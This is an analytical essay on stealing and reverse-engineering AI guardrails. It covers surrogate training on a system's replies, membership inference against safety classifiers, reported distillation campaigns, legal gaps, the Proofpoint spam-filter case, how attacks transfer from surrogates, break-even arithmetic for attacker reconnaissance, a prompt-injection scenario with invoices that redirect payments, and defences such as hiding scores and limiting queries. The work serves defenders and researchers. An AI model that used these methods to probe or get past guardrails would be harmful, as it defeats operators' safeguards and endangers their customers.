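A bank that considers letting investment advice through nine times as bad as wrongly blocking a question should set its guardrail's threshold at 0.1. A thief who trains a surrogate on the bank's decisions also copies this preference, and may have to retune the surrogate for a business that weighs the two errors differently.

The written policy can be short. At AWS's limit of 200 characters per topic, the definitions of 20 denied topics would fill a page or two. Most of the work is in deciding what the rules should be and learning from complaints which wordings block customers they shouldn't.

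| What the owner paid for | Free equivalent | What a thief can get from the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples of general harms | Public datasets | Decisions learned from the examples, but not the examples |
| Policy on general harms | Public lists of hazards | Decisions, and a guess at the rules |
| The bank's own rules | None that fits exactly | Decisions on the subjects the thief thinks to ask about |
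| Thresholds | Default settings | The bank's balance between missed violations and false alarms |
| Tuning on customers' conversations | None | Better decisions on similar conversations |

### Three separate losses

Yao and colleagues describe reverse-engineering as a threat to the guardrail's "proprietary integrity" and to the system's security, and they mention the privacy of the rules together with intellectual property. These harms affect different people, and each can occur without the others.

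The loss of intellectual property falls on whoever earns money from the guardrail. If the bank rents its guardrail from a vendor, the vendor loses sales when other companies use a copy. The bank still has a working guardrail and loses at most an advantage over rival banks.

Exposing confidential rules can hurt the bank even if nobody copies the guardrail. Suppose the bank temporarily blocks discussion of a merger it hasn't announced. A customer who notices that harmless questions about the other company produce the blocked message has learned something investors would pay for, without training a surrogate or discovering any other rule. A thief, meanwhile, could build a good surrogate without ever asking about that company. Exposure can sometimes help the public. When researchers mapped what Chinese chat services censor, users learned what those services were withholding from them.

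A copy of a guardrail that helps attackers harms the bank and anyone the attack reaches, regardless of the guardrail's market value. For example, an attacker can benefit from downloading the open guardrail that the bank uses without taking anyone's intellectual property.

### Why steal what is free?

The case against stealing as a motive is that many guardrails are free. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma are available to download. IBM's Granite Guardian has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard became available to download in 2025. LlamaGuard3 was downloaded 335,571 times in one month, which shows considerable demand for such models.

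Some of the data and hazard categories needed to build a guardrail are also free. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues list WildGuard's public training data among the sources that a commercial product may use. They started with the categories in AILuminate, a public list of 12 hazards from the industry group MLCommons. A company that wants to block hate speech or instructions for making weapons therefore doesn't need to steal anyone's policy or data.

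Yao and colleagues already had two free guardrails, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which they used to score the surrogates' replies. They don't report how well either would have done on the surrogates' test of separating harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the experiment can't show that copying ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen3 produces a better filter than downloading one. Their surrogate also has 8 billion parameters, as many as the larger version of Llama Guard 3, so it is unlikely to be cheaper to run.

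Free guardrails have weaknesses. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose Llama Guard 3 to label their data because it did best among several candidates, but its F1 score, averaged over the categories, was only 0.517. Some of the shortfall may reflect differences between its categories and theirs. Most open guardrails also need a graphics processor to answer quickly, whereas one of the small copies took about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor. A commercial filter could be more accurate or faster than the free ones, which might make it worth stealing. But a surrogate copies only the victim's decisions, so its speed depends on the model the thief trains.

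### What has no free substitute

The main objection to this argument is that a free guardrail isn't tailored to a particular business. The recipe's developers ran into this problem when they wanted to detect leaks of confidential company information. They found no public standard that covers such leaks and no public dataset to train on, so they had to group these leaks with personal data in a broader category.

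The bank has a similar problem. The recipe has a category for harmful medical, legal and financial advice, but the bank wants to block all investment advice, even sensible advice. It also wants to stop its assistant from promising loans. A guardrail tuned on thousands of conversations with the bank's customers would handle borderline questions that no public dataset contains.

However, only some buyers would want those decisions. Another bank with similar legal duties might save months of work by copying them, but a hospital or a games company would gain almost nothing. The rival bank could instead write its own rules and give them to an open guardrail that reads a policy. It couldn't download the tuning, though, so the copy is worth roughly what the rival would spend to collect and label its own conversations. That could be a substantial amount, but nobody seems to have published an estimate.

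### What a guardrail can reveal about its training data

Customers' conversations are valuable for tuning partly because they are private, and a classifier trained on them may leak information about them. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an outsider can tell which conversations a safety classifier was trained on. One of its examples is a classifier that detects users in distress, which developers may need to train on real accounts of self-harm or mental illness.

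The attacker already has a conversation x and its correct label y. The stronger of the two main attacks compares the target with a reference classifier that never saw the conversation:

score = log P_target(y | x) − log P_reference(y | x)

If both classifiers give the correct label a probability of 0.9, the score is zero. If the target gives it 0.9 and the reference only 0.45, the score is about 0.69, which suggests the target memorised the answer. The score is most informative when a conversation is hard to classify, because a classifier that hadn't seen it would have little reason to be confident. So Hughes and colleagues used a third classifier to select the most ambiguous conversations and attacked only those.

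The experiments used pairs of classifiers trained on separate data, with each serving as the reference for the other. The classifiers were built from four open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the data covered toxicity, jailbreaks and mental health. The measure of success was the chance that the attack scored a conversation from the training data higher than one from outside it, where 0.5 is guessing. In a test on Reddit posts about depression, the attack reached 0.61 to 0.65 on posts in general and 0.87 on the ambiguous ones. The 0.87 is less certain because the ambiguous set had only 20 posts per label.

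The paper's headline result is harder to interpret. According to the abstract, an attacker can recover 19% of the conversations flagged for distress at a 5% false-positive rate, 3.5 times as many as with the best existing methods alone. Those methods would then recover about 5.4%, barely more than the 5% expected from guessing. But in the detailed results for this kind of data, the existing reference attack recovers between 6.7% and 18.9% without the selection step. The improvement may therefore be smaller than 3.5 times, or the abstract may be comparing against a weaker attack.

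The practical risk also depends on how many of the attacker's candidates were in the training data. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 conversations, 100 of which were used to train the classifier. At the headline rates, the attack flags 19 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so only 30% of the flagged conversations are from the training data. If the classifier had been trained on 500 of the 1,000, that figure would be 79%.

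The bank's customers would find this attack difficult because it requires the classifier's probabilities, and they see only an answer or a blocked message. A surrogate would provide probabilities, but surrogates probably match the original classifier least closely on ambiguous inputs, where the attack works best. Hughes and colleagues also trained their classifiers on at most 5,000 examples each, and acknowledge that commercial classifiers trained on far more data may memorise differently.

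How an owner prepares the training data can change the risk. The attack became more successful when Hughes and colleagues repeated training examples to make up for a shortage, and less successful when they added paraphrases instead. Adding small amounts of random noise to the classifier's output also weakened the attack, while reducing the classifier's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Removing the vulnerable examples looked impractical because nothing in their content set them apart.

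### Reported copying of whole models

The nearest known case to the theft of a guardrail is the large-scale copying of whole models that AI companies reported in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, to improve their own models by training on its replies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

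Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI complained to a US House committee about copying by DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*.

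The copiers wanted capabilities such as reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which wouldn't interest someone stealing a guardrail. Anthropic warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, the part a guardrail thief would want. These campaigns show that companies will copy a rival's model through queries when it saves them enough money, but not that anyone considers a guardrail worth the effort of stealing.

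Two details in Anthropic's account relate more closely to guardrails. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so it could use the grades in training, much as Yao and colleagues had the victim system rate their surrogate's replies. DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects, which would mean it was building its own restrictions rather than copying Claude's.

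Stealing a guardrail might take far fewer queries. Labelling the 97,000 prompts in the CPU recipe would take less than 1% of the traffic that Anthropic reported, though about as much as the campaign that Google noticed. John Hultquist of Google warned that smaller companies face the same risk if they have trained models on sensitive business data, as the bank may have done.

These reports come from companies with a commercial interest in stopping the copying and from a government that treats China as a rival. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) objects to the double standard. On 1 September 2026, the US Department of Justice argued in support of OpenAI that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use. Eight days later, US security agencies condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. The objection is about whether the copying should be called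 theft and does not address whether it happened.

### Copying through queries under US law

Someone who copies a guardrail through a paid account may not be breaking any law. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026), a law student's analysis of distillation, finds gaps in each of the US laws that might apply. Copyright requires a human author, so it doesn't protect a model's outputs. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access, but a customer with a valid account is authorised. That argument wouldn't cover the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic describes.

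Terms of service are the most direct protection. Major AI providers forbid customers from training competing systems on their outputs, and can sue a customer who does so for breach of contract. A provider can't easily sue someone who buys the outputs from that customer, because the buyer never agreed to the terms. A ban on training may also not cover a rival who works out the bank's 20 rules without training a model.

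Trade-secret law is less settled. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants had a hacker collect 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but a federal appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that collecting it with a bot could be "improper means". Similarly, any customer of the bank can see one decision but not the whole policy. But Tiwari points out that the *Compulife* defendants went beyond what the website implicitly allowed, whereas a paying customer has express permission to send queries.

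Two bills before Congress address distillation, but both are still in committee. They cover only foreign adversaries and other foreign entities of concern, so neither would stop one American bank from copying another's guardrail.

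## From knowing the guardrail to attacking the system

A copied guardrail that nobody would buy can still be useful to someone who wants to get past the original. Yao and colleagues assert that reconnaissance makes later jailbreaks and prompt injections easier, although they never attempt one. Their claim depends on four premises:

1. The system's replies depend on the guardrail.
2. The replies contain enough information for an outsider to imitate the guardrail, either with a surrogate or with a set of inferred rules.
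3. A request that gets past the imitation also gets past the real guardrail.
4. Preparing attacks this way is cheaper, or harder to notice, than trying requests on the real system.

The first two have partial support. Yang and colleagues, for example, identified guardrails from replies alone, but nobody has shown that a surrogate closely matches a commercial guardrail's decisions. Whether any of this helps an attacker depends on the other two. Rehearsing on a surrogate is misleading if its weaknesses don't carry over to the real guardrail, and pointless if testing attacks directly on the target takes no more resources and is no easier to detect.

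### The Proofpoint case

In 2019, security researchers went through most of these steps with a spam filter. Proofpoint's Email Protection, which screens business email, wrote scores for each message into the header, the technical part of an email that most people never open.

According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers sent many emails through the product, collected the scores and trained a copy of the classifier to predict one of them, "mlxlogscore". This score generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher values for safer messages. They then used the copy to find which words affected the score. "Asset" was among the words that scored well, and "software" was among those that scored badly. Finally, they used these findings to write malicious emails that the real product scored favourably.

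The flaw received the number CVE-2019-20634 in the public list of known security vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CVE 2019 20634* cites slides from the DerbyCon security conference, where two consultants gave the talk *42* (Landers and Pearce, 2019).

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title transposes two digits of the CVE number, argued that the researchers had copied only one part of a larger system. Most customers also used a newer engine that updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. The copied score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes. The technique also relied on customers' mail servers returning messages sent to nonexistent addresses with the scores still in the header, which customers could prevent with a recommended setting.

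Accounts differ on how far the attack got. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the malicious emails as "going undetected", and MITRE ATLAS also says that the researchers bypassed the system. The official record says only that an attacker could write emails that receive better scores, "with a goal of delivering malicious emails". None of these accounts says how many emails the researchers tried or how many reached an inbox.

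Proofpoint had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but it was right to distinguish a good score from a delivered email. Similarly, someone whose request passes the bank's word filter still has to get it past the topic filter and get the model to answer.

The vulnerability has a low severity score of 3.7 out of 10. According to Intruder, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, the score is based on a complex attack that causes a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability. It therefore mostly reflects what the headers revealed, rather than the malicious emails that might follow. The vulnerability scored 4.3 under an older version of the scoring system, which rated the attack as less complex.

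The case supports the idea that weaknesses found on a copy can carry over to the original, at least to its scores. It doesn't show that copying the product took less effort than testing words on it directly, which the researchers could have done because they could read the real score of every email that came back.

MITRE ATLAS also records a similar case involving Kaspersky's antimalware software. Researchers trained a copy on the product's verdicts, and most of the malicious files they prepared using the copy got past the original. The researchers could also inspect the part of the product that ran on the user's computer, an advantage the bank's customers don't have.

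### Whether a weakness carries over

If a surrogate made the same decision as the victim on every request, any request that got past the surrogate would also get past the victim. Real surrogates don't always match the victim. Jagielski and colleagues argue that higher fidelity lets more attacks transfer, but a high fidelity score doesn't guarantee much transfer.

To see why, take a set of test requests. Let u be the share that the policy forbids but the surrogate allows, and d the share on which the surrogate and the victim disagree. In the worst case, all the disagreements fall among the forbidden requests that the surrogate allows, so

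transfer ≥ 1 − d/u

Copy B of the bank's guardrail disagreed with the original on 4 of 100 requests and let 8 forbidden ones through. All eight also got past the original, but 96% fidelity guarantees only that at least four would. If B had let only four through, the same fidelity would not have guaranteed that any of them would get past the original. Fidelity is therefore least informative about strict guardrails, because they have few gaps and a few disagreements can account for every gap in the copy.

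An attacker who searches for inputs that get past the surrogate will find gaps it shares with the victim, but also false gaps, where the surrogate is wrong about how the victim behaves. Searching harder may turn up more of these false gaps.

Some kinds of attack carry over better than others. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal numbers, and they prove the difference in a simple case. Suppose the surrogate turns a text x into a list of internal numbers, r(x), and gives it the score w · r(x), a weighted sum. The victim has the same numbers transformed by an invertible matrix Q, with weights that compensate:

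victim's score = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹r(x)) = w · r(x)

The surrogate and the victim give every text the same score, so any change to the text changes both scores equally. But adding δ to the internal numbers changes the surrogate's score by w · δ and the victim's by w · (Qδ), which is usually different. If Q is a random rotation of 4,096 numbers, the δ that works best on the surrogate has, on average, only about 1% as large an effect on the victim, and half the time it moves the victim's score in the wrong direction.

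An outsider can change only what they send, so their attacks on the bank's guardrail are the kind that can carry over from a surrogate. But the proof shows why white-box access to a surrogate isn't white-box access to the victim. Even if the two agree on every text, an attacker may learn little about the victim's weights and internal numbers from the surrogate's.

Attacks that transfer to some models can fail on others. Gupta and colleagues prepared text attacks on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others. A single attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target model. Models built on the same underlying language model as those used to prepare the attack seemed more likely to share the weakness.

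This suggests that an attacker should choose a surrogate from the same family as the victim, but that may not be enough. In *Snare* (2026), attacks prepared on an open model almost never worked on a version of it with a small amount of extra training, or vice versa. The extra training was a defence against such attacks, so an ordinary update might not have the same effect.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of transfer as well established but says researchers lack a detailed understanding of when and why it occurs. It analyses 10,000 attack texts per model and finds that transfer depends partly on the harmful request, as well as on the two models. So an attacker who gets one request past a surrogate and then past the bank can't assume that the next request will transfer too.

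Most of this research concerns models' safety alignment. A separate guardrail makes a simpler decision than a model that writes whole answers, and this simplicity might make its weaknesses easier or harder to reproduce.

### Later attacks on language models

*Targeting Alignment* (Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 70% of the time when rehearsed on a surrogate built from half of the model, compared with 22% when aimed at the model directly. This is the kind of comparison needed to support the fourth premise. But the researchers used full access to Llama 2 to build the surrogate, and an attacker with that access has no need for reconnaissance. The result doesn't show how well a surrogate trained on the target's replies would work. The attacks also targeted the model's alignment rather than a guardrail.

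In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) attacked a model protected by layered safeguards. They succeeded 71% of the time when they could query the system and see which layer had blocked a request, but 33% of the time when they prepared the attack without querying it. The 33% result is evidence that attacks can transfer between systems, since the researchers had developed that attack only on a stand-in. The safeguards were also stricter than would be practical for most services, because the researchers had set them to refuse 15% of harmless requests.

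The same results suggest that rehearsal can't replace direct trial, because attackers who could query the target succeeded more than twice as often. However, the difference of 38 percentage points doesn't isolate the value of reconnaissance, because those attackers used the target's replies both to learn about the safeguards and to refine the attack. Rehearsal gave the operator nothing to notice until the attack itself. An attacker who expects a ban after a few attempts might therefore prefer a 33% chance on the first contact to a 71% chance after a long series of suspicious queries.

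Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, found that attackers who didn't know the exact question a guardrail had to answer about each text could do as well as attackers who did, so using thousands of queries to recover the operator's wording would have gained them nothing in that study. The best type of attack differed between guardrail products, so knowing which product the operator has installed may be more useful than knowing its policy. Kanwat measured only whether attacks fooled the guardrail, and a model behind it might still have refused.

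### When reconnaissance pays for itself

Even if a surrogate's weaknesses carry over to the target, building the surrogate takes queries. Suppose a direct attempt on the bank succeeds 1 time in 100, and an attempt prepared with a surrogate succeeds 1 time in 5. A successful attack then takes an average of 100 direct attempts or 5 prepared ones, so the surrogate saves 95 attempts per successful attack.

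Let p be the success rate of direct attempts, p′ that of informed attempts, and R the number of reconnaissance queries. Over n successful attacks, reconnaissance saves queries if

n × (1/p − 1/p′) > R

If reconnaissance takes 4,000 queries, roughly the number of prompts in each of Yao and colleagues' training sets, the break-even point is 4,000/95 = 42.1 attacks, so reconnaissance reduces the total number of queries from the 43rd attack onward. By then, a direct attacker would have made 4,300 attempts on average, and an informed one 4,000 reconnaissance queries plus 215 attempts.

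These success rates are invented, but simple assumptions about the bank's system would produce them. If the guardrail lets 1 attempt in 20 through and the model complies with 1 in 5 of those, then 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. An attacker with a perfect surrogate of the guardrail would send only requests that the guardrail allows, and would succeed 1 time in 5. A surrogate of the guardrail alone could not raise the rate further, because the model would still refuse the other 4 in 5 requests.

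The break-even point depends much more on the direct success rate than on the informed one:

| Direct success rate | Informed success rate | Attempts saved per attack | 4,000 queries pay off from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 98 | 41st attack |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 | 95 | 43rd attack |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 80 | 51st attack |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 | 50 | 81st attack |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 5 | 15 | 267th attack |
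| 1 in 4 | Every time | 3 | 1,334th attack |

Even a mediocre surrogate is useful against a strong defence. If 1 informed attempt in 20 succeeds instead of 1 in 5, the attacker needs only eight more attacks to break even. When the defence is weak, a perfect surrogate saves little, as the last row shows. That row combines the bank's guardrail from the earlier example, which let through 10 of 40 forbidden requests, with a model that always complies. An attacker would need to get through more than a thousand times before 4,000 queries of reconnaissance were worthwhile.

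This calculation overstates the benefit of reconnaissance in two ways. It assumes that every attack needs a new search, but an attacker who finds a gap can often reuse it. If one gap worked for all 43 attacks, a direct attacker would need about 100 attempts to find it and 42 more to reuse it, far fewer than 4,000. The calculation also assumes that a direct attacker learns nothing from failure. Someone who has had 50 wordings refused will probably guess better on the next attempt, so the direct success rate should rise over time.

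Reconnaissance can also take far fewer than 4,000 queries. If 50 prompts were enough to identify an open guardrail, and rehearsing on the downloaded copy raised the success rate to 1 in 5, the first attack would save more queries than the reconnaissance used. Several attackers can also share one surrogate. A group that sold access to it could reach 43 attacks quickly even if no customer made more than two.

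### How detection and policy changes affect the calculation

For an attacker, getting caught is worse than paying for the queries, and an operator is more likely to notice refusals than ordinary answers.

At the same success rates, a direct attacker gets 99 refusals for every successful attack and an informed attacker gets 4, which is 95 fewer. But reconnaissance causes refusals too. If the bank refused half of the 4,000 reconnaissance queries, that would add 2,000 refusals, and the informed attacker would have fewer in total from the 22nd successful attack onward. If the queries resembled ordinary customers' questions, of which the bank blocks 4%, reconnaissance would add only 160 refusals, and the informed attacker would have fewer in total from the second successful attack onward.

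However, the attacker learns only about a quarter as much from each of these quiet queries as from one that the bank is equally likely to block or allow. If the attacker sent four times as many to compensate, 16,000 queries would produce 640 refusals, and reconnaissance would reduce the total from the seventh attack onward. Quiet reconnaissance therefore takes longer but may still attract less attention, unless the operator also monitors the volume of queries.

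Suppose the bank closes any account after 20 refusals. A direct attacker has an 18% chance of getting through before losing the account, and an informed attacker has a 99% chance. But the reconnaissance would have used up 8 accounts if it drew 160 refusals, or 100 accounts if it drew 2,000. How much this hinders the attacker depends on how hard it is to open an account. A bank that checks customers' identities could make 100 accounts very hard to get, while a public chat service that asks only for an email address might not slow the attacker much.

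Changes to the policy hurt an informed attacker more than a direct one, because the informed attacker has already spent queries on building a surrogate. If a change made the surrogate useless after 20 attacks, the attacker would have spent 4,000 queries to save only 1,900 attempts. An attacker who makes ten attacks a month needs the surrogate to stay useful for more than four months to break even.

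However, the change has to affect the weaknesses that the attacker uses. A new rule about mortgages doesn't make a surrogate less useful for questions about share funds. It's unclear how much Proofpoint's five-minute updates would hinder an attacker, because the company doesn't say how much a typical update altered the scores. If most updates added only a few new spam phrases, a copy from the previous week might still have predicted most scores well. A surrogate can also lose much of its accuracy and still be worthwhile, as the table shows.

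### Why prompt injection is different

Reconnaissance and attack can be the same activity. Someone attempting a jailbreak tries a request, reads the reply and revises the request if it is refused. Lowd and Meek's work on spam filters showed that an attacker can look for one gap without learning the whole policy.

An attacker who uses prompt injection may get no such feedback. Suppose the attacker sends invoices with hidden instructions to change the account number for a payment, and waits for the bank's customers to upload them to the assistant. If no money arrives, the guardrail may have caught the instructions, the model may have ignored them, or the customer may never have uploaded the invoice. The attacker can't tell which, so the failure does little to help them improve the next attempt.

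The attacker therefore has to learn about the guardrail beforehand, for example by opening their own account at the bank, uploading test invoices and reading the replies. Each invoice gets only one chance, so the benefit of preparation is now extra successes rather than saved attempts. If preparation raises the success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, then 100 invoices would give about 20 successes instead of 1. If the preparation took 4,000 queries, that is about 210 queries for each of the 19 extra successes, which could be worthwhile if each one diverts a payment.

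Kanwat's threat model allows for this situation. The untrusted text may be a user's message, a retrieved document or another program's output, and the attacker sees no scores in the main tests. McKenzie and colleagues also note that operators may use layered safeguards to protect AI agents from prompt injection. However, they tested only harmful requests, so their 71% and 33% figures may not apply to prompt injection.

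The most useful information is also different for an attacker who wants to plant instructions in an invoice. A wrong account number breaks none of the bank's 20 rules, so the attacker gains more from learning whether the guardrail checks uploaded documents at all than from learning the rules. A surrogate trained on customers' chat messages could match the guardrail perfectly on those messages without showing whether the guardrail checks documents.

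The tests by Man and colleagues suggest that feedback helps attackers with prompt injection. But none of the papers discussed here compares prompt injections made with and without first studying the same product, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The Proofpoint case resembles prompt injection more than jailbreaking. A spammer writes text for someone else's inbox and usually doesn't find out whether the filter stopped it. The researchers got that feedback from the returned emails.

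Proofpoint's reply also points to a limit on what an attacker can learn from a test account. Its newer engine scored messages separately for each recipient, so a good score in one inbox might not carry over to another. The bank's assistant might similarly apply different rules or permissions to business customers than to the attacker's personal account. But if the bank treats all customers alike, the attacker doesn't need a surrogate, because they can use the test account to practise on the victim guardrail itself. The bank can see that practice, but it may look like a customer uploading a few odd invoices.

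## What defenders can hide, detect or change

An operator that can't tell an attacker's practice attempts from a customer's odd requests may try to keep the guardrail secret. Security engineers have long distrusted that approach. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. One reason for this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that designs leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a design.

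### What a guardrail's key would be

A good encryption key is random and easy to replace, and someone who intercepts many encrypted messages learns practically nothing about it. No part of an ordinary guardrail has all three properties. Customers can guess many of the bank's 20 rules, and the bank can't swap them for others because it still needs to prevent the same things, such as giving investment advice. The parameters φ are harder to guess, but every reply reveals something about the decisions they produce. The threshold for blocking is easy to change, but an attacker can find a gap without knowing the threshold.

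A guardrail with no gaps wouldn't need a secret key, because even someone who knew all 20 rules and every parameter couldn't get investment advice through it. Real guardrails have gaps, and secrecy only delays the people looking for them. The bank can still apply Kerckhoffs's principle by asking how many forbidden requests would get through if an attacker had the rules and the software.

### Publishing the rules

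The main reason to publish a policy is that it helps the people it affects. A customer who knows that the assistant won't discuss investments can go straight to an adviser. If the guardrail blocks a harmless question, the user can point to the rule and argue that it doesn't apply. Outside researchers can also use the published policy to check whether the guardrail follows it.

Defenders may withhold details of their guardrails because attackers can use them to decide where to look for weaknesses. For example, an attacker who has the exact list of blocked words knows which words to avoid. Some rules also contain sensitive information. Publishing a rule against discussing an unannounced merger would reveal the merger.

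These arguments are mostly about different information. The bank could publish its lasting rules and keep the word lists, thresholds, test prompts and temporary rules secret. In the earlier notation, it would publish most of R and hide φ.

Developers already publish a lot about their guardrails. OpenAI and Anthropic post usage policies and long documents on how their models should behave, and Anthropic has described how it trains classifiers from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Alibaba releases the weights of Qwen3Guard. Meta also releases Llama Guard, but it must approve downloads of one small version from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested that version using a public copy from another source that needed no approval.

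### Hiding scores and reasons

If the bank hides the guardrail's scores and shows only an answer or a blocked message, an outsider who trains a surrogate has less to learn from. How much this helps depends on the classifier. Hiding the scores made a large difference to the copies that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained on a classifier with 100 classes. In *RADEP*, which tested classifiers with ten classes, the copies lost only 1.2 to 4.5 points of accuracy. A guardrail that only allows or blocks has two classes, so the effect will probably be closer to the smaller one.

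Hiding a classifier's scores hinders attackers who want to steal it, build a surrogate to rehearse attacks on, or use its probabilities to find out which conversations it was trained on. It does little against someone looking for a single gap, who only needs to know whether a request got through.

Hiding a probability doesn't hurt the bank's customers, but hiding the reason for a block leaves them unsure whether to reword the question, ask somewhere else or complain. The bank could compromise by giving reasons by phone. An honest customer with one complaint would lose a few minutes, but a prober with 4,000 queries couldn't make that many calls.

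### Making refusals look alike

The bank could also show the same message whether the guardrail or the model refused. It would have to match the other signals that reveal a guardrail, such as response codes and timing, and recognise the model's refusals to replace them. An outsider would then struggle to tell which refusals reflect the bank's rules. A surrogate trained on those refusals would learn a mixture of the rules and the model's own refusal behaviour.

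This wouldn't stop every kind of reconnaissance. Yang and colleagues' test for identifying a product would still work, because it depends on which harmless prompts a system refuses, not on how it words the refusals.

With a uniform message, customers would lose the more helpful refusals. For example, the refusal to help frighten a neighbour included an offer to write a polite complaint instead. Customers also would not know whether a refusal came from a bank rule, which they could dispute, or from the model's caution, which rewording the request might resolve.

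### Distorting replies to suspicious queries

Yao and colleagues suggest three countermeasures but test none of them: monitoring requests and replies for signs of probing, withholding or obscuring replies to suspicious queries, and changing the policy over time.

*RADEP* describes one way to do the second. It gives each query q a suspicion score based on how unsure the classifier is:

S(q) = α₁(1 − P) + α₂H + α₃(1 − M) + α₄σ

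P is the probability of the most likely answer, H measures how widely the probability is spread over the answers, M is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and σ is a separate estimate of the classifier's uncertainty. The system's designers set the weights α₁ to α₄ using validation data, which are examples kept apart from the training data. Two thresholds divide the scores into low, medium and high suspicion, and the system adds more noise to its answer at each level. For more suspicious queries, it may also change the answer itself. In tests on four image datasets and three extraction attacks, the framework's query detection was 72.5% to 95.9% accurate.

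This would work badly for the bank. A guardrail's confidence is lowest on borderline requests, and honest customers send those too, for example when they ask whether shares are riskier than bonds. Changing a verdict is also more serious than adding noise to a probability. Turning a "block" into an "allow" would let a forbidden request through, so the bank could safely change verdicts only from "allow" to "block".

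Suppose the bank randomly blocks 1 in 10 borderline questions that it would normally allow. A prober could ask each question three times, and only 1 in 1,000 of these normally allowed questions would be blocked every time. A customer who asks such a question once would have a 10% chance of being wrongly refused. The bank could stop probers from learning more through repetition by always giving the same answer to the same question, but then a customer who was wrongly refused could not get an answer by repeating the question.

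### Ten defences against several attacks

The October 2026 benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* shows how much the choice of attack can matter. It covers six extraction attacks on language models, ten defences and two adaptive attacks. The defence tests used 1,000 queries per attack, with an open 72-billion-parameter model as the victim and a 7-billion-parameter one as the starting point for the copies.

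Three of the defences change the victim's replies to make them worse training material. ADS alters how the victim chooses its words, DOGe trains the last layer of the model to write replies that teach badly, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each answer before release. The table shows how many percentage points each added to or took from a copy's average accuracy on test tasks:

| Defence | SeqKD (trains directly on the replies) | QEDKS (also asks follow-up questions) | SODA (learns to prefer the victim's replies to its own) |
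|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | −0.83 | −3.51 | +0.58 |
| DOGe | −1.07 | +0.43 | −0.20 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.34 | −0.78 | −0.59 |

ADS weakened one attack the most and slightly helped another. Seven of the nine changes are smaller than one point and have no error bars, so some may be due to chance.

Three other defences plant a hidden signal in a model's replies so that its owner can detect the signal in a copy. The signals often failed to transfer to the copy. One detector, Radioactivity, gave almost the same p-value, about 0.00000003, for QEDKS copies trained on replies with and without the signal. Such a low value would normally be overwhelming evidence of the signal, but here it couldn't show that the signal had transferred.

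DuFFin, a defence that doesn't rely on query detection, compares a suspect model's answers with the victim's. Extracted copies scored higher than unrelated models in only 2 of 12 comparisons, fewer than the roughly 6 expected by chance.

In the adaptive attacks, the copier tried to remove any signal by paraphrasing the replies, or translating them into French and back, before training. Both methods weakened Radioactivity's evidence, but they also made the copies much less like the victim. Translation lowered the similarity score from 0.377 to 0.088. The original evidence was already weak in that test (a p-value of 0.309), so the result shows little about how well a strong signal would survive.

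Most of these defences would be hard to apply to a guardrail, because a fixed "blocked" message has no wording to alter and nowhere to hide a signal. They could matter if the surrogate learns from whole replies, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues. To show that a rival had copied its filter, the bank would do better to look for shared mistakes. It could plant some by having the guardrail block a few meaningless strings, much as *RADEP* trains a model to give preset answers to secret trigger queries. But a rival that never sent those strings, or similar ones, might not copy the planted mistakes.

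### Limiting the number of queries

A limit of 50 requests a day per account would spread 4,000 queries over 80 days, though someone with 80 accounts could still send them all in a day. The limit would affect few of the bank's customers, but a firm whose staff share one account might reach it by noon.

The limit mainly hinders people who want a surrogate to sell or to rehearse attacks on. Someone who needs 50 prompts to identify an open guardrail, or who expects to find a gap after four attempts, can send all of those prompts on the first day.

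Even copying a model may take only a small number of queries. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, SeqKD produced a copy with 60.7% average accuracy from 100 queries and one with 60.5% from 10,000. Both copies started from a capable 8-billion-parameter model, which probably already had most of that ability. That model would not have contained the bank's rules, so a query limit should do more to slow someone trying to copy them.

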